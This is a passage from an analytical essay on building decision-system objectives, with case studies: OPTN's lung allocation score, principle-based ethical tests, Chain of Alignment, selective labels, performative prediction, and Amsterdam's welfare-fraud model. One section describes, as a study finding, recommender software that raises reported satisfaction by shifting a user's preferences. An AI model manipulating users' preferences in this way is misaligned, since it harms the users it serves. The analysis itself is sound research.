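Federal regulations also counted against the old priorities, because they prohibit allocation policies from depending on where a patient lives or is registered, except as far as other requirements, such as efficient placement, make this necessary. The medical case for favouring nearby patients was also weaker than one might expect. Alcorn describes an analysis by the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR) that found no relationship between distance and how long lung recipients lived. Long journeys could still do harm that the analysis missed, because hospitals already decline lungs when they expect the delay to cause problems. But the finding led the committee to justify points for proximity by cost and logistics instead of survival.

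The SRTR then simulated possible scores using real records of donors and patients. Miller and Alcorn (2021) describe two rounds of simulations in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, the briefing for OPTN's board. The first round compared four sets of weights, including one with 40% on efficiency and one with 40% on biological difficulty. Miller and Alcorn say the second round reflected the roughly 40% that people had given biological difficulty in the exercise, but Alcorn's own report of the exercise gives 18%.

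Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used the first round's data to show how far each goal could be advanced and how much that would set back the others. They found, for instance, that raising the weight for children above 30% would not help children further. The committee used this work to narrow the options.

During the first round, the committee also decided to count survival over five years after a transplant instead of one. About 90% of recipients live for at least a year, so a one-year measure hardly distinguishes between them. Some people worried that nobody could predict survival so far ahead. The committee replied that the five-year model was almost as accurate as the one-year model, with a C-statistic of 59.3% against 60.6%. Like AUC, the C-statistic measures how well a model ranks patients, and guessing would score 50%. Neither model was therefore much better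 than guessing, and a quarter of the final score depends on the five-year one.

The second round of simulations held the weights for biology, children and former living donors at 15%, 20% and 5%, and varied the efficiency weight and the ratio of the urgency weight to the survival weight. *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system* (Valapour, Lehr and colleagues, 2022) reports the results for patients listed in 2018 and 2019, averaged over ten runs of each simulation.

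| Urgency to survival | Weight on efficiency | Deaths on the waiting list | Median distance (nautical miles) | Lungs flown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | – | 435 | 195 | 81.3% |
| 1:1 | 10% | 260 | 353 | 79.0% |
| 1:1 | 15% | 269 | 283 | 73.1% |
| 1:1 | 20% | 280 | 236 | 69.4% |
| 2:1 | 10% | 231 | 345 | 78.2% |
| 2:1 | 15% | 236 | 288 | 73.5% |
| 2:1 | 20% | 247 | 245 | 70.6% |

All six options cut deaths by more than a third and reduced the share of lungs that travelled by air, even though distance had far less weight than before. The old rule gave no advantage to a patient 20 miles away over one 240 miles away, so teams often flew when they could have driven. The new scale gives more points to patients within driving distance. When lungs travel far, they usually go to someone with a much higher score.

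The committee chose equal weights for urgency and survival, with 10% for efficiency. In the simulation, counting urgency double would have prevented another 29 deaths on the waiting list. The committee accepted these additional deaths because equal weights sent more lungs to the people likely to live longest with them. The simulation provided little direct evidence that this would save lives overall. It followed recipients for only two years, in which 23.4% died under equal weights and 23.7% when urgency counted double, a difference well within the variation between runs. Most of the benefit would have to come later, so the choice depended on how to weigh early deaths against extra years for people who would already live longer.

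### The adopted score

Each patient gets a rating from 0 to 100 on every factor, and the composite score is

$$\text{score}=\sum_k W_kR_k,$$

where $R_k$ is the rating on factor $k$ and $W_k$ is its weight. A patient whose urgency rating is 75.608 gets 25% of that, or 18.902 points.

The rating scales also involve value judgements. The survival scale is a straight line, so each extra day is worth the same. The urgency scale is a curve, on which a day matters more to people with few days left. Miller and Alcorn explain that someone who can wait four days loses a quarter of their remaining chance when a day passes, while someone who can wait 100 days loses only 1%.

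The system also kept one strict age cutoff. Patients who join the list before turning 18 get 20 points, and those who join later get none. That is twice the maximum for efficiency, so a child outranks an otherwise identical adult however far away the child is. Requests for a sliding scale were among the main themes of the public comments, according to a committee meeting summary (OPTN, 2021). The committee replied that it had no clinical evidence for one, that federal law singles out children as a group, and that very small patients already get points for their height. Its members worried that hospitals might refer some children late, and that this could reflect differences in race or access to care. They left such cases to a review board that can grant exceptions.

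OPTN's ethics committee supported the general approach. It said that a composite score makes priorities easier to see, but warned that vulnerable groups must not bear a disproportionate share of the burdens (Messick, 2021, *Ethical Considerations of Continuous Distribution in Organ Allocation*). In the simulations, transplant rates rose for children and Latino patients but fell for patients aged 65 or over and, under most of the options, for Black and white patients. Deaths on the waiting list fell in every age group.

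OPTN's board made the final decision, approving the policy unanimously on 6 December 2021, according to UNOS's *Continuous distribution format provides a single, composite score for each match*. The lung committee had told participants in advance that the majority's answers would not bind it, because it had to comply with federal law. In its proposal, the committee justified each part of the score by a legal requirement, such as making the best use of organs or promoting patients' access to them. It also gave ethical reasons, including the "fair innings" principle, that everyone should have a chance at a life of normal length. The weights therefore get their authority from a public body applying a statute, and eight minutes of answers from 196 volunteers could only inform that body's decision.

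OPTN could have given the old priorities much more influence by adopting the formula from the match runs, which Alcorn lists as a possible backup policy in case people could not agree on anything more ambitious. The formula would have removed the barrier at 250 miles but kept most of the old emphasis on distance. The committee instead treated it as an accurate description of what the old rule did, and compared it with what people wanted and what the law required. The large gap between the 81% and the 10% in the exercise made it clear what to change.

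### Results since 2023

The new system began on 9 March 2023. OPTN (2024) compared its first year with the year before. For every 100 years that patients spent waiting, transplants rose from 281 to 327 (16%), while deaths and removals of patients who had become too sick for a transplant fell from 24 to 17 (29%).

The new weights cannot account for all of the improvement. The simulations had predicted a slightly lower transplant rate and almost no change in the number of transplants, since a different ranking does not create more donors. Yet OPTN (2023) found 11.2% more lung-alone transplants in the first six months under the new weights than in the previous six. The 2024 annual report by OPTN/SRTR describes a large increase in available donors, especially older ones and those whose hearts had stopped before donation. More lungs would reduce deaths under any rule. The simulations are better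 evidence about the ranking itself, because they applied the old and new rules to the same donors, but Valapour and colleagues caution that the simulations may not predict what happens to real patients.

Women still receive transplants less often than men, but the gap has narrowed. HealthDay's *Women continue to be less likely to receive lung transplants than men* describes a study of 6,878 adults listed for a transplant between March 2022 and March 2024. After adjustment for other differences, women's transplant rate was 0.68 times men's before the change and 0.84 times men's afterwards. The score does not include sex, but the points for unusually short patients may have helped narrow the gap, since women are shorter on average.

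OPTN had to correct the rating scale for blood type within seven months. Three biological factors make it hard to find a match: blood type, height, and antibodies that would attack many donors' organs. The committee rated all three on one curve, according to the share of donors each factor rules out for a patient. Miller and Alcorn argue that the shared curve replaced an ethical debate about the three factors with "objective and measurable medical criteria". But medical data could not determine the curve's shape. The committee considered a straight line and a gentler curve, then chose a steep one that saves most of the points for the patients who are hardest to match. People with blood type O can accept lungs from only about half of donors. A straight line would have given them about half of the five points for blood type, and the steep curve gave them less. OPTN's *18-month monitoring report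 available for lung continuous distribution policy* says that OPTN changed the blood-type scale on 27 September 2023 to improve access.

The first patients to receive lungs under the new system will not reach five years after their transplants until March 2028, so nobody can yet check directly whether counting five-year survival has had the intended effect.

In 2020, OPTN planned to convert kidneys and pancreases after lungs, then livers and intestines, and finally hearts and transplants such as hands and faces. OPTN's announcement of the first-year results, *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent*, still describes lungs as the first organ to make the change. For hearts, Zilberstein and colleagues proposed in 2026 to ask people to compare the results of whole policies, which avoids the vagueness of comparing goals in words. Alcorn expected the other committees to reuse the lung committee's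 methods but not its clinical conclusions. A kidney, for example, tolerates a long journey better than a lung does and often travels on an ordinary commercial flight, so the lung scale for distance would suit kidneys poorly.

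## Writing principles first and using data to apply them

OPTN's lung committee learned a lot from past rankings and volunteers' answers, but it justified the score with a statute. Some researchers would have designers build every objective this way, first stating and defending a norm, then using data to find out what it requires in a particular case. These designers start with a bridge premise, so the is-ought argument does not count against them. But it is hard to write norms that are definite enough to apply without using the data to define them.

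### Principles as tests

The most detailed proposal is in *Taking Principles Seriously*, by Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), who are critics of learning values by observation. They start from an "action plan", a rule of the form "if these reasons apply, do this", and apply three principles from ethical theory: generalisation, respect for autonomy and maximising utility. Each principle gives a "test proposition" for the plan, a claim that must be true if the plan is right. They then use observation to check whether the claim is true.

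The generalisation principle rests on the idea that a reason which justifies an action for me justifies it for anyone else in the same position. I must therefore be able to believe that my reasons would still hold if everyone acted on them. Write $R(x)$ when the reasons apply to agent $x$, and $D(x)$ when $x$ does what the plan says. Agent $a$'s plan passes only if

$$\Diamond_a P\Big(R(a)\wedge D(a)\wedge \forall x\,\big(R(x)\Rightarrow_x D(x)\big)\Big).$$

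The part in large brackets describes a world where the reasons apply to $a$, $a$ acts on them, and everyone treats the same reasons as justifying the same action. $P$ means that such a world is physically possible. $\Diamond_a$ means that $a$ can rationally believe it is possible.

Software that controls an ambulance might turn on the siren whenever this would shorten the journey. Saving time is a reason to use the siren on nearly every trip, including a drive back to the garage. The test is whether sirens would still save time if all ambulances used them on all trips. The plan fails if drivers would learn to ignore them. A designer can investigate this by surveying drivers and using their answers as evidence of how they would behave. The test doesn't depend on whether they approve of sirens. A narrower plan to use the siren only in emergencies would probably pass, since drivers already give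 way to ambulances that do so.

A designer might try to cheat by adding an irrelevant detail to the plan. If the plan applied only to ambulances from one small hospital, sirens would stay rare and keep working. Kim and colleagues rule this out by requiring the plan to state the most general conditions that the agent thinks justify the action. But code shows only which conditions trigger a siren, not which of them the designer regards as reasons. Someone has to judge whether the hospital's name is relevant, without help from a survey of drivers.

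Hooker uses the same feature to answer the common objection that ethical rules have too many exceptions for logic to handle. In a position paper in Nerode and Liu's *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (2024), he points out that the test assesses an action together with its reasons, so a plan can be as specific to its context as the reasons are. This is a good reply to the worry that the method can produce only blunt rules such as "never use a siren". It also makes it more important to state the reasons honestly.

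The utility principle requires the action expected to do the most good among those that pass the other two tests. Applying it depends more on data than applying the other two principles does. In some countries, drivers joining a main road are expected to wait for a gap, while in others they push in and drivers on the main road adjust. A self-driving car should wait where waiting is expected, because pushing in would surprise people and could cause a crash. Local opinion about good driving is therefore relevant to what the car should do because it is evidence of what is dangerous.

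Respect for autonomy rules out plans that the agent must believe to be incompatible with someone else's ethical plans, unless that person has given informed consent. Suppose a pedestrian runs in front of a car while another car follows closely behind. Not braking will certainly kill or badly injure the pedestrian, so the principle rules it out. Braking might cause a collision from behind, but the principle allows it because the driver behind may still escape injury. Kim and colleagues therefore conclude that the car must brake.

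They say that braking passes even if avoiding the collision is improbable. The test therefore gives the same answer whether the chance of a crash is 5% or 95%, and the utility principle is never used to compare the harms, because only one plan is left. Many people would accept this at 5%, but at 95%, with a family in the car behind, it is a controversial position on how to weigh certain harm to one person against probable harm to several. The principle behind the test settles that question without data, so someone who disagrees has to argue against the principle.

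Kim and colleagues mainly want to show how ethics and observation can work together. They do not try to defend their three principles in full or claim that the list is complete. Their method limits the software a designer can use, since the part that makes ethically relevant decisions has to consist of explicit rules. They suggest that a designer with a neural network could extract rules that approximate its behaviour and test those. The approximation would have to be good in unusual cases, which are often the ones that raise ethical problems.

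### Constraints, priorities and weights

Designers can write principles into an objective as constraints that rule out options, as strictly ordered priorities, or as weighted terms. The choice of form can decide the outcome when the principles conflict, but it hardly matters when they agree.

*Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two routes and a traveller who cares twice as much about time as about fuel. The city route takes 1.8 units of time and uses 2.0 units of fuel, while the highway takes 2.1 and uses 1.2. The table adds two versions with limits.

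| How the principles combine | Route |
|---|---|
| Time first, with fuel only to break ties | City |
| Time has twice the weight of fuel | Highway (5.4 against 5.6) |
| Fuel must not exceed 1.5; then minimise time | Highway |
| Time must not exceed 2.0 and fuel must not exceed 1.5 | Neither |

When principles are ranked in a strict order, the smallest gain on the first overrides any loss on the second. Freedman and colleagues could use a strict order for kidney exchange, with the number of transplants first, because many combinations of swaps gave the same number. If journey time were ranked ahead of fuel use, fuel would almost never affect the choice, because journey times almost never tie exactly.

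A designer could treat times within 0.5 of each other as equal and compare those routes on fuel, but this can make the comparisons circular. Suppose three routes take 1.8, 2.2 and 2.6, and each slower route uses less fuel. The second beats the first on fuel, and the third beats the second on fuel, but the first beats the third on time because they differ by 0.8. The designer can avoid this by keeping only the routes within 0.5 of the fastest and choosing the one that uses the least fuel. This rules out the third route and selects the second.

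Weights always produce an answer, and they allow a large gain on one principle to make up for a small loss on another. This is why OPTN preferred them to its old classes for distance. But Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that the result depends on the units. If fuel is measured in units twice as large, the fuel figures for the two routes become 1.0 and 0.6. The weighted totals are then 4.6 for the city route and 4.8 for the highway, so the city route has the lower total and is chosen under the same 2-to-1 weights. Weights also allow any principle to be outweighed. If a ban on racial discrimination is only a heavily weighted term, a large enough gain on other principles will override it.

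A constraint prevents that trade, but several constraints together can rule out every option. This could happen with the braking car. If braking were certain to cause a fatal crash behind it, both braking and not braking would be incompatible with somebody's plans, and both would fail the simple version of the autonomy test. The car still has to do something, so a designer who uses constraints needs a rule for cases in which every option breaks one.

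Constraints also don't determine what the system learns within them. Arnold and colleagues proposed imposing written ethical rules on a machine that otherwise learns from human behaviour. In 2019, Kim and colleagues objected that any norms the machine still learned by observation would have no justification. A chatbot forbidden to use racist language could still learn from its users that lying is normal. By 2021, Kim and colleagues also described their own principles as constraints, but they kept the objection and let the machine learn only facts. Their proposal combines two of the forms, with generalisation and autonomy as constraints and utility as the quantity to maximise within them.

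Even the utility principle leaves a choice about how to combine people's welfare. Kim and colleagues add it up, but say that this is partly to keep the exposition simple and that one could instead maximise the welfare of the worst-off person. Hooker's position paper in Nerode and Liu recommends a formula that covers both, known as alpha fairness. For people with utilities $u_1,\dots,u_n$, the standard form is

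$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{u_i^{\,1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha},$$

with logarithms in place of the fraction when $\alpha=1$. At $\alpha=0$ it is the ordinary sum, and as $\alpha$ grows, the worst-off person counts for more. It ranks policies in the same order as the power mean described earlier, with $p=1-\alpha$.

Hooker proposes training models to maximise this quantity instead of minimising prediction error. He argues that the usual fairness measures, such as equal acceptance rates, ignore how being accepted or refused affects someone's life. He also cites work showing that a suitable $\alpha$ can produce a desired degree of equality between several groups at once. But a designer who adjusts $\alpha$ until the groups' acceptance rates match has made equal rates the real aim. To use the formula as a principle, the designer has to justify a value of $\alpha$ before seeing the rates it produces.

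### Public objectives and expert rules

Kim and colleagues take their principles from philosophy. In another approach, the public chooses the aims and experts choose the means. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to chatbots that answer questions about mental health.

The usual practice is to ask people which of two responses is better, but their answers mix what they want with their predictions about which response will achieve it. Suppose Alice is comparing two chatbot replies to someone in a crisis. She wants the person to survive, so she picks the reply she thinks makes this most likely. But she has no medical training and may be wrong about which reply that is.

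Konya and colleagues write a person's approval of an action $a$ roughly as

$$\sum_j (\text{how much the person wants objective } j)\times(\text{how much they think } a \text{ raises its chance}).$$

Suppose Alice and Bob both give survival a weight of 1. Alice thinks a reply urging the user to call a helpline raises the chance of survival by 0.2, and Bob thinks the reply lowers that chance by 0.1. Alice approves of the reply and Bob disapproves, although they want the same thing. The remedy is to ask the public only about objectives and take the predictions from experts.

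To write the objectives, the researchers recruited about 600 Americans in two groups. The first group discussed the issues online and submitted more than 1,000 statements about good outcomes, bad outcomes and values. GPT-4 turned the statements with broad support into draft objectives, and seven mental health professionals revised the wording. The second group then voted on them. The researchers kept an objective if more than 75% of voters supported it overall and more than 66% did in every demographic group, thresholds they call somewhat arbitrary. The result was a list of objectives for each of three kinds of question, from general information to emergencies. Each complete list had the support of 96 to 98% of voters, and of at least 92% in every demographic group.

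The experts then wrote 9 to 27 rules for each kind of question. For example, the public didn't want users to form clinically inaccurate beliefs, and under a matching rule, the chatbot must never promise that a treatment "will" work. Several experts judged whether each rule would help or hurt each objective. GPT-4o then scored chatbot replies on how well they followed the rules, and a weighted average gave each reply one score.

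On 65 replies, this score agreed closely with experts' direct ratings of how well the replies served the objectives (a correlation of 0.84), which is good evidence that the written rules capture what the experts think. Nobody followed any users, so the result isn't evidence that users would be better off. Either Alice or Bob must be wrong about helplines, and the experts could all be wrong about them too. The method at least makes whether helplines help a medical question, which a trial could answer.

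A smaller result supports asking experts whether a rule serves the objectives instead of whether they favour it. Rules that experts judged to serve the objectives tended to be more useful in scoring replies, while rules they personally supported tended to be less useful. Both correlations were weak, and with so few experts and replies they are only suggestive.

The very high support for the objectives is less impressive than it looks. An earlier exercise that asked the public about a whole policy for chatbots reached 76% support, and Konya and colleagues suspect that support rose because the new exercise separated aims from predictions. But the objectives may also be easier to agree with, since hardly anyone would vote against compassion or against users understanding their diagnosis. The procedure keeps only shared aims, so it cannot show what to do about aims that divide people. The sample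 was also unusually friendly to AI. Only 19% of participants were more concerned than excited about it, compared with 52% of Americans in a 2023 survey.

A conflict between two popular objectives is even harder to resolve. If the child-welfare agency used this method, nearly everyone would support both protecting children from serious harm and not investigating families needlessly. The agency still wouldn't know whether a missed case is twice or ten times as bad as a needless investigation. If the experts then write a rule with a threshold, they set that ratio themselves, making a value judgement in place of the public, even though it looks like a technical decision.

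The mental health study has a mild form of this problem. Participants ranked the objectives by importance, but the score weights each rule by its average effect on all of them, so the objective people ranked last counts as much as the one they ranked first. The study's formula allows objectives to have different weights, and using the public's would be an easy improvement. Setting those weights would take more data than the ranking, which does not show how much more one objective matters than the next.

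### Separating what a value means from how much it counts

Two people may disagree about a "sustainable" route because one cares more about the environment, or because one takes "sustainable" to mean using little fuel and the other takes it to mean making little noise. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues separate these disagreements by fitting two models. The first, called the "grounding", scores how well each option serves each value. The second estimates how much weight a particular person gives to each value. Fitting the second model is a form of inverse reinforcement learning in which the reward is based on a short list of named values instead of being unrestricted.

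The method learns the grounding from experts' comparisons of options on one value at a time. The experts judge how much better one option is than another, because a weighted sum depends on the size of each difference. Knowing only that the highway is greener than the city route would not show whether the saving in fuel is worth the extra time. Where experts cannot give exact comparisons, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest asking people to rate each option on a scale and calculating the comparisons from the ratings.

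They tested this step in two simulations. One used a road network based on part of Shanghai, with sustainability, comfort and efficiency as the values. In the other, a firefighter had to balance professionalism, meaning good and safe practice, against proximity, meaning saving as many people as possible whatever the consequences. The software recovered the road scores almost perfectly but did less well with the firefighter scores, which followed rules that depended on the situation. The researchers could check these results only because they had written the correct scores themselves.

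To work with real people, the method would need someone to list the relevant values first. It also assumes that everyone has roughly the same idea of what each value means. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that people may differ, since "fairness" can mean balanced give and take or an equal division of work, but they think societies do agree on some values in some contexts, such as autonomy in medicine. Finally, the method assumes that people choose according to a weighted sum of their values. If someone treats one value as a strict limit, the model will represent that limit as a large weight, and might allow a trade-off that the person would refuse.

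The separation is still useful to an institution. A transport agency could take the grounding of "sustainable" from engineers and set the weights itself by a public decision, instead of learning them from drivers' habits. If a later government cares more about emissions, it can change one weight. Anyone who thinks the engineers have left out traffic noise can challenge the grounding without reopening the argument about weights. But weights learned from drivers' choices are descriptive data like any other, and calling them a "value system" does not supply a bridge premise.

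### Constitutions and social roles

Developers of language models also write down their norms. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec. In Constitutional AI, a training method, a language model judges responses by written principles, and developers use its judgements to train a model. The public can supply these principles, as it did in an earlier project that Konya and colleagues cite.

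They object that a principle may leave most of the judgement to the model that applies it. Their example is the instruction "Choose the response that has the most good qualities". A model cannot follow it without deciding which qualities are good and how to compare them, so the public influences only the wording. Rule-based rewards, which OpenAI's researchers have also used, replace such principles with precise rules about behaviour that a model can check more objectively.

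Making a rule precise can also make it wrong in some cases. A rule that the chatbot must immediately acknowledge the user's distress is easy to check, but a user who has just said that they are bleeding may need instructions before sympathy. Someone who understood why the rule exists would see this, and a vague principle such as "show compassion" allows for it. Keeping the objective next to the rule, as the chain of alignment does, lets a reviewer notice when following the rule would defeat the objective.

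Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether preferences should be the starting point, and argue for norms tied to a system's social role. A pharmacist's duty to check a prescription, for example, does not come from adding up what customers want, and most customers would more readily approve of a pharmacist who didn't check. On this view, the designer of a medical chatbot should ask what a good adviser in that position owes to patients. Joe Edelman and colleagues argue for models of value that represent more of what lies behind a choice than a ranking of options can. Such a model might distinguish someone who reads angry political posts to stay informed from someone who reads them out of habit.

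Roles give a designer more definite norms than "do good" does, and data can show what people now expect of a pharmacist or a screener. But a role can be unjust. Assessors at St George's may have thought that protecting the school from certain applicants was part of their job. What a role requires, like what a promise or an official manual requires, still needs a separate justification. New systems can also lack an established role. Nobody had settled what a social media feed should do for its readers before companies built one.

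### Objections and replies

Critics of this approach can object that someone still has to choose the principles, and philosophers have not agreed on them. A review of the field, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), infers that no single ethical system would suit every situation, and finds growing interest in combining several. But combining systems requires a rule for resolving conflicts between them, and choosing between constraints, priorities and weights is another ethical decision.

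Kim and colleagues would reply that their principles follow from what it is to act for a reason, so they are not simply a matter of taste. If that argument succeeds, anyone who acts for reasons is committed to the principles. People who reject the argument can see which premise they reject, whereas they might not even know that a model trained on past decisions contains an ethical position. A public body can adopt a principle without winning the philosophical argument, by using a procedure that people accept, as OPTN did under its statute.

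Another objection is that applying a principle also requires data. A machine must learn from examples to recognise an emergency, and GPT-4o learned from human writing what counts as acknowledging distress. Kim and colleagues accept this but insist that learning does "none of the normative work". Their claim is plausible for the ambulance, because if the software wrongly predicts that drivers will keep giving way, the drivers' behaviour will reveal the mistake, and correcting it does not change the principle.

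It is less plausible for words that describe and evaluate at once. Two of the public's concerns in the mental health study were compassion and harmful stereotypes. A grader deciding whether a reply is compassionate or a stereotype is harmful has to make some of the judgements that the principle was supposed to settle in advance. Unlike with the sirens, no later event will reveal a mistake. The labelling experiments showed that people's verdicts can change when they know they are enforcing a rule. As a partial check, a developer can therefore ask a sample of the public whether particular replies violate the principle, and compare their verdicts with the model's. Where the two differ, the principle's writers can say which reading they meant and add the case to the text as an example.

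## Testing and revising the objective in use

Developers usually test an objective on records from before the system existed. An objective can pass such tests and still fail in use, because the records lack some people's outcomes and because people respond to the system once it starts making decisions about them.

### Outcomes known only for the people selected

A bank finds out whether someone repays a loan only if it grants the loan. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes appear in the data. Liu and colleagues give the example of bail, where risk tools predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime before trial. If the judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody learns what they would have done if released.

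D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the problem as a graduate student advising a company that made small loans. The company could use repayment records to check whether the software was right to reject loans that its officers had approved, but it had no such records for loans that the software would have approved and the officers had rejected.

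Suppose 1,000 people apply. The officers approve 600, of whom 60 default. The software would approve 500 of those 600, including 30 of the defaulters, and 200 people the officers refused. If all 200 would repay, 30 of the software's 700 borrowers would default, or about 4%. If none would repay, 230 would default, or about 33%. More records of the same kind would not narrow this range.

The uncertainty remains when the bank adds costs. Say that refusing a good borrower is half as bad as lending to a bad one. Among the 100 people whom only the officers approved, the software avoids 30 defaults but refuses 70 good borrowers, a net loss of 5. The other 200 people could add a loss of 200 or a gain of 100, so the software might be anything from 205 worse than the officers to 95 better. For a cost ratio $\ell$ (here 0.5), the width of this range per applicant is

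$$(1+\ell)\,P(\text{officers refuse and software approves}).$$

D'Amour also points out that a lender's records show its bad loans, which cost it money, but not its wrongful refusals, which harm applicants.

An analyst can fill the gap by assuming, for instance, that refused applicants would repay as often as approved applicants with the same recorded features. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses an assumption of this kind to get exact answers, provided every type of applicant has some chance of approval. But the assumption is false if officers noticed something not in the file, such as evasive answers at an interview.

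Other methods use differences between decision-makers. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes one called contraction. It starts with the people whom lenient judges released, whose outcomes are known. The software picks the riskiest of them to detain until its release rate matches a stricter judge's, and the analyst compares the outcomes of the people each would release. This works if the lenient and stricter judges receive similar cases.

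D'Amour discusses a newer method by Ben-Michael and colleagues, which uses a randomised trial in which only some officers see the software's advice. Because both groups receive about the same number of would-be defaulters, a group that approves 20 fewer of them must have refused 20 more. The trial can show which group decides better, although nobody sees what the refused applicants would have done. For software that decides alone, the trial can only narrow the range of possible answers.

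An institution can also collect the missing outcomes directly. A bank can lend to a small random sample of people it would normally refuse, and a welfare office can check a random sample of applications. Both accept some bad loans or needless checks to find their mistakes. A court is much less free to do this, because it cannot reasonably choose whom to jail at random.

### Predictions that change what they predict

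In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because people act on a published forecast and so change the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call this effect performativity. A prediction can help cause the outcome it describes, as when a platform expects someone to like a video, displays it prominently and the person clicks on it. It can also prevent that outcome, as when an app reports that a road is quiet and drivers fill it.

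Economists showed in the 1950s that such a forecast can still come true. Suppose an app forecasts how full a bridge will be, from 0 to 1, and drivers avoid it more when the forecast is higher. If the forecast is $\hat y$, the result is

$$y=0.8-0.6\,\hat y.$$

A forecast of 0.8 produces a result of 0.32, but a forecast of 0.5 produces 0.5. If the result changes without jumps as the forecast changes, at least one forecast will match the result it produces.

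Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining the model. If the app keeps using the latest result as its next forecast, its forecasts are 0.8, 0.32, 0.61, 0.44 and so on, and each error is 60% as large as the last. If drivers reacted twice as strongly, each error would be larger than the one before and the forecasts would never settle. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a general theorem by Perdomo and colleagues that, under certain conditions, retraining converges if the data do not respond too strongly to the model.

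The result is a stable model, one that fits the data its own use produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare it to an echo chamber, because nothing in those data gives its developers a reason to doubt it. A different model might have smaller errors once it was in use, but the data from the stable one generally do not show this. Let $D(\phi)$ be the data that arise under the current model $\phi$. The average error of a new model $\theta$ after deployment is

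$$\text{Risk}(\theta,D(\phi))+\bigl[\text{Risk}(\theta,D(\theta))-\text{Risk}(\theta,D(\phi))\bigr].$$

The first term shrinks when the model learns more about people as they are. The part in brackets is the effect of steering, which changes people so that the model fits them better. A platform whose objective is to predict clicks can succeed either way.

This makes accuracy a poor test of an objective in use. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however predictions affect events, but that the accurate predictions are often undesirable. For example, a school might tutor only the pupils it expects to pass. If it predicts that a group of weak pupils will fail, they get no tutoring and fail. The opposite prediction would also have been accurate, because the pupils would have been tutored and passed.

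People may also change their behaviour to get a better score. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) mentions borrowers who alter their finances to suit a credit model until the model no longer works. Suppose people with many credit cards used to default more often. An applicant who cancels four cards the week before applying gets a better score without becoming more able to repay. The old records were correct, but they came from a time when nobody had this reason to cancel a card. An applicant who pays off debts, by contrast, improves both the score and the chance of repayment. A designer should ask how people could most easily raise their scores, and whether the institution would want everyone to do that.

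### Preferences that the system changes

A feed can also change what its readers want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the usual model of reinforcement learning to allow for this. With states $S$, actions $A$ and transition probabilities $T$ as before, but a reward function $R_\theta$ that can change, the extended version is

$$M=\langle S,\Theta,A,T,R_\theta\rangle,$$

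where $\theta$, one member of the set $\Theta$, stands for the person's preferences at the moment. The system's actions can change $\theta$, and the same event can have a different value under each $\theta$.

Suppose a reader values a calm news post at 3 and an angry one at 1. After a month of angry posts, she values calm posts at 1 and angry ones at 4. The angry feed is worse than the calm one by her original preferences (1 against 3), but she now rates it higher than she originally rated the calm feed (4 against 3). Software that maximises the satisfaction she reports from moment to moment over several years therefore does best by changing her preferences, even if no designer intended it. The paper argues that existing alignment techniques may systematically encourage such questionable influence.

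Judging the feed by her original preferences would remove this incentive, but it would also penalize a feed that gradually taught her to enjoy chemistry. Records can show that her preferences changed and why, but the designer needs a bridge premise about which preferences count. Asking her in advance which changes she would welcome would help, though her answer would also depend on her preferences at the time.

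A lasting change in behaviour can come from a change in the recommender rather than in people's tastes. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment with a temporary content-moderation campaign meant to promote social good. The campaign made the platform more engaging, and the effect continued after it ended. The researchers' explanation is that the recommender learned from people's behaviour during the campaign and then showed them a different mix of content. Changes in the categories people saw help to distinguish this from simple persuasion. A company that tries a new objective for a month should therefore keep measuring afterwards, since switching back may not restore the old feed.

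### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, software to choose which welfare applications its investigators should examine. Officials had reason to be careful, because the Dutch authorities had used an algorithm and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud, a national scandal that brought down the government in 2021. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the technical results.

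The model predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy". Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and more than half of their investigations of applications find no wrongdoing. The city wanted fewer investigations, with more of them finding errors. It projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 features that excluded gender, nationality and age. These records had the selective labels problem, since they covered only people the city had already chosen to investigate. More than half of the training cases were labelled worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

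Lighthouse Reports compared Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures, using the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (false positive share) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% |

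The model was harsher on Dutch applicants by the second measure and on non-Dutch applicants by the others. The city chose to equalize the false positive share, because a needless investigation harms people and it wanted every group to share that harm equally. But when two groups have equal false positive shares, their false discovery rates differ unless the model flags them equally often, because the false discovery rate is the false positive share divided by the share flagged. If the false positive share is 15% in both groups, and the model flags 35% of one group and 50% of the other, the false discovery rates are 43% and 30%.

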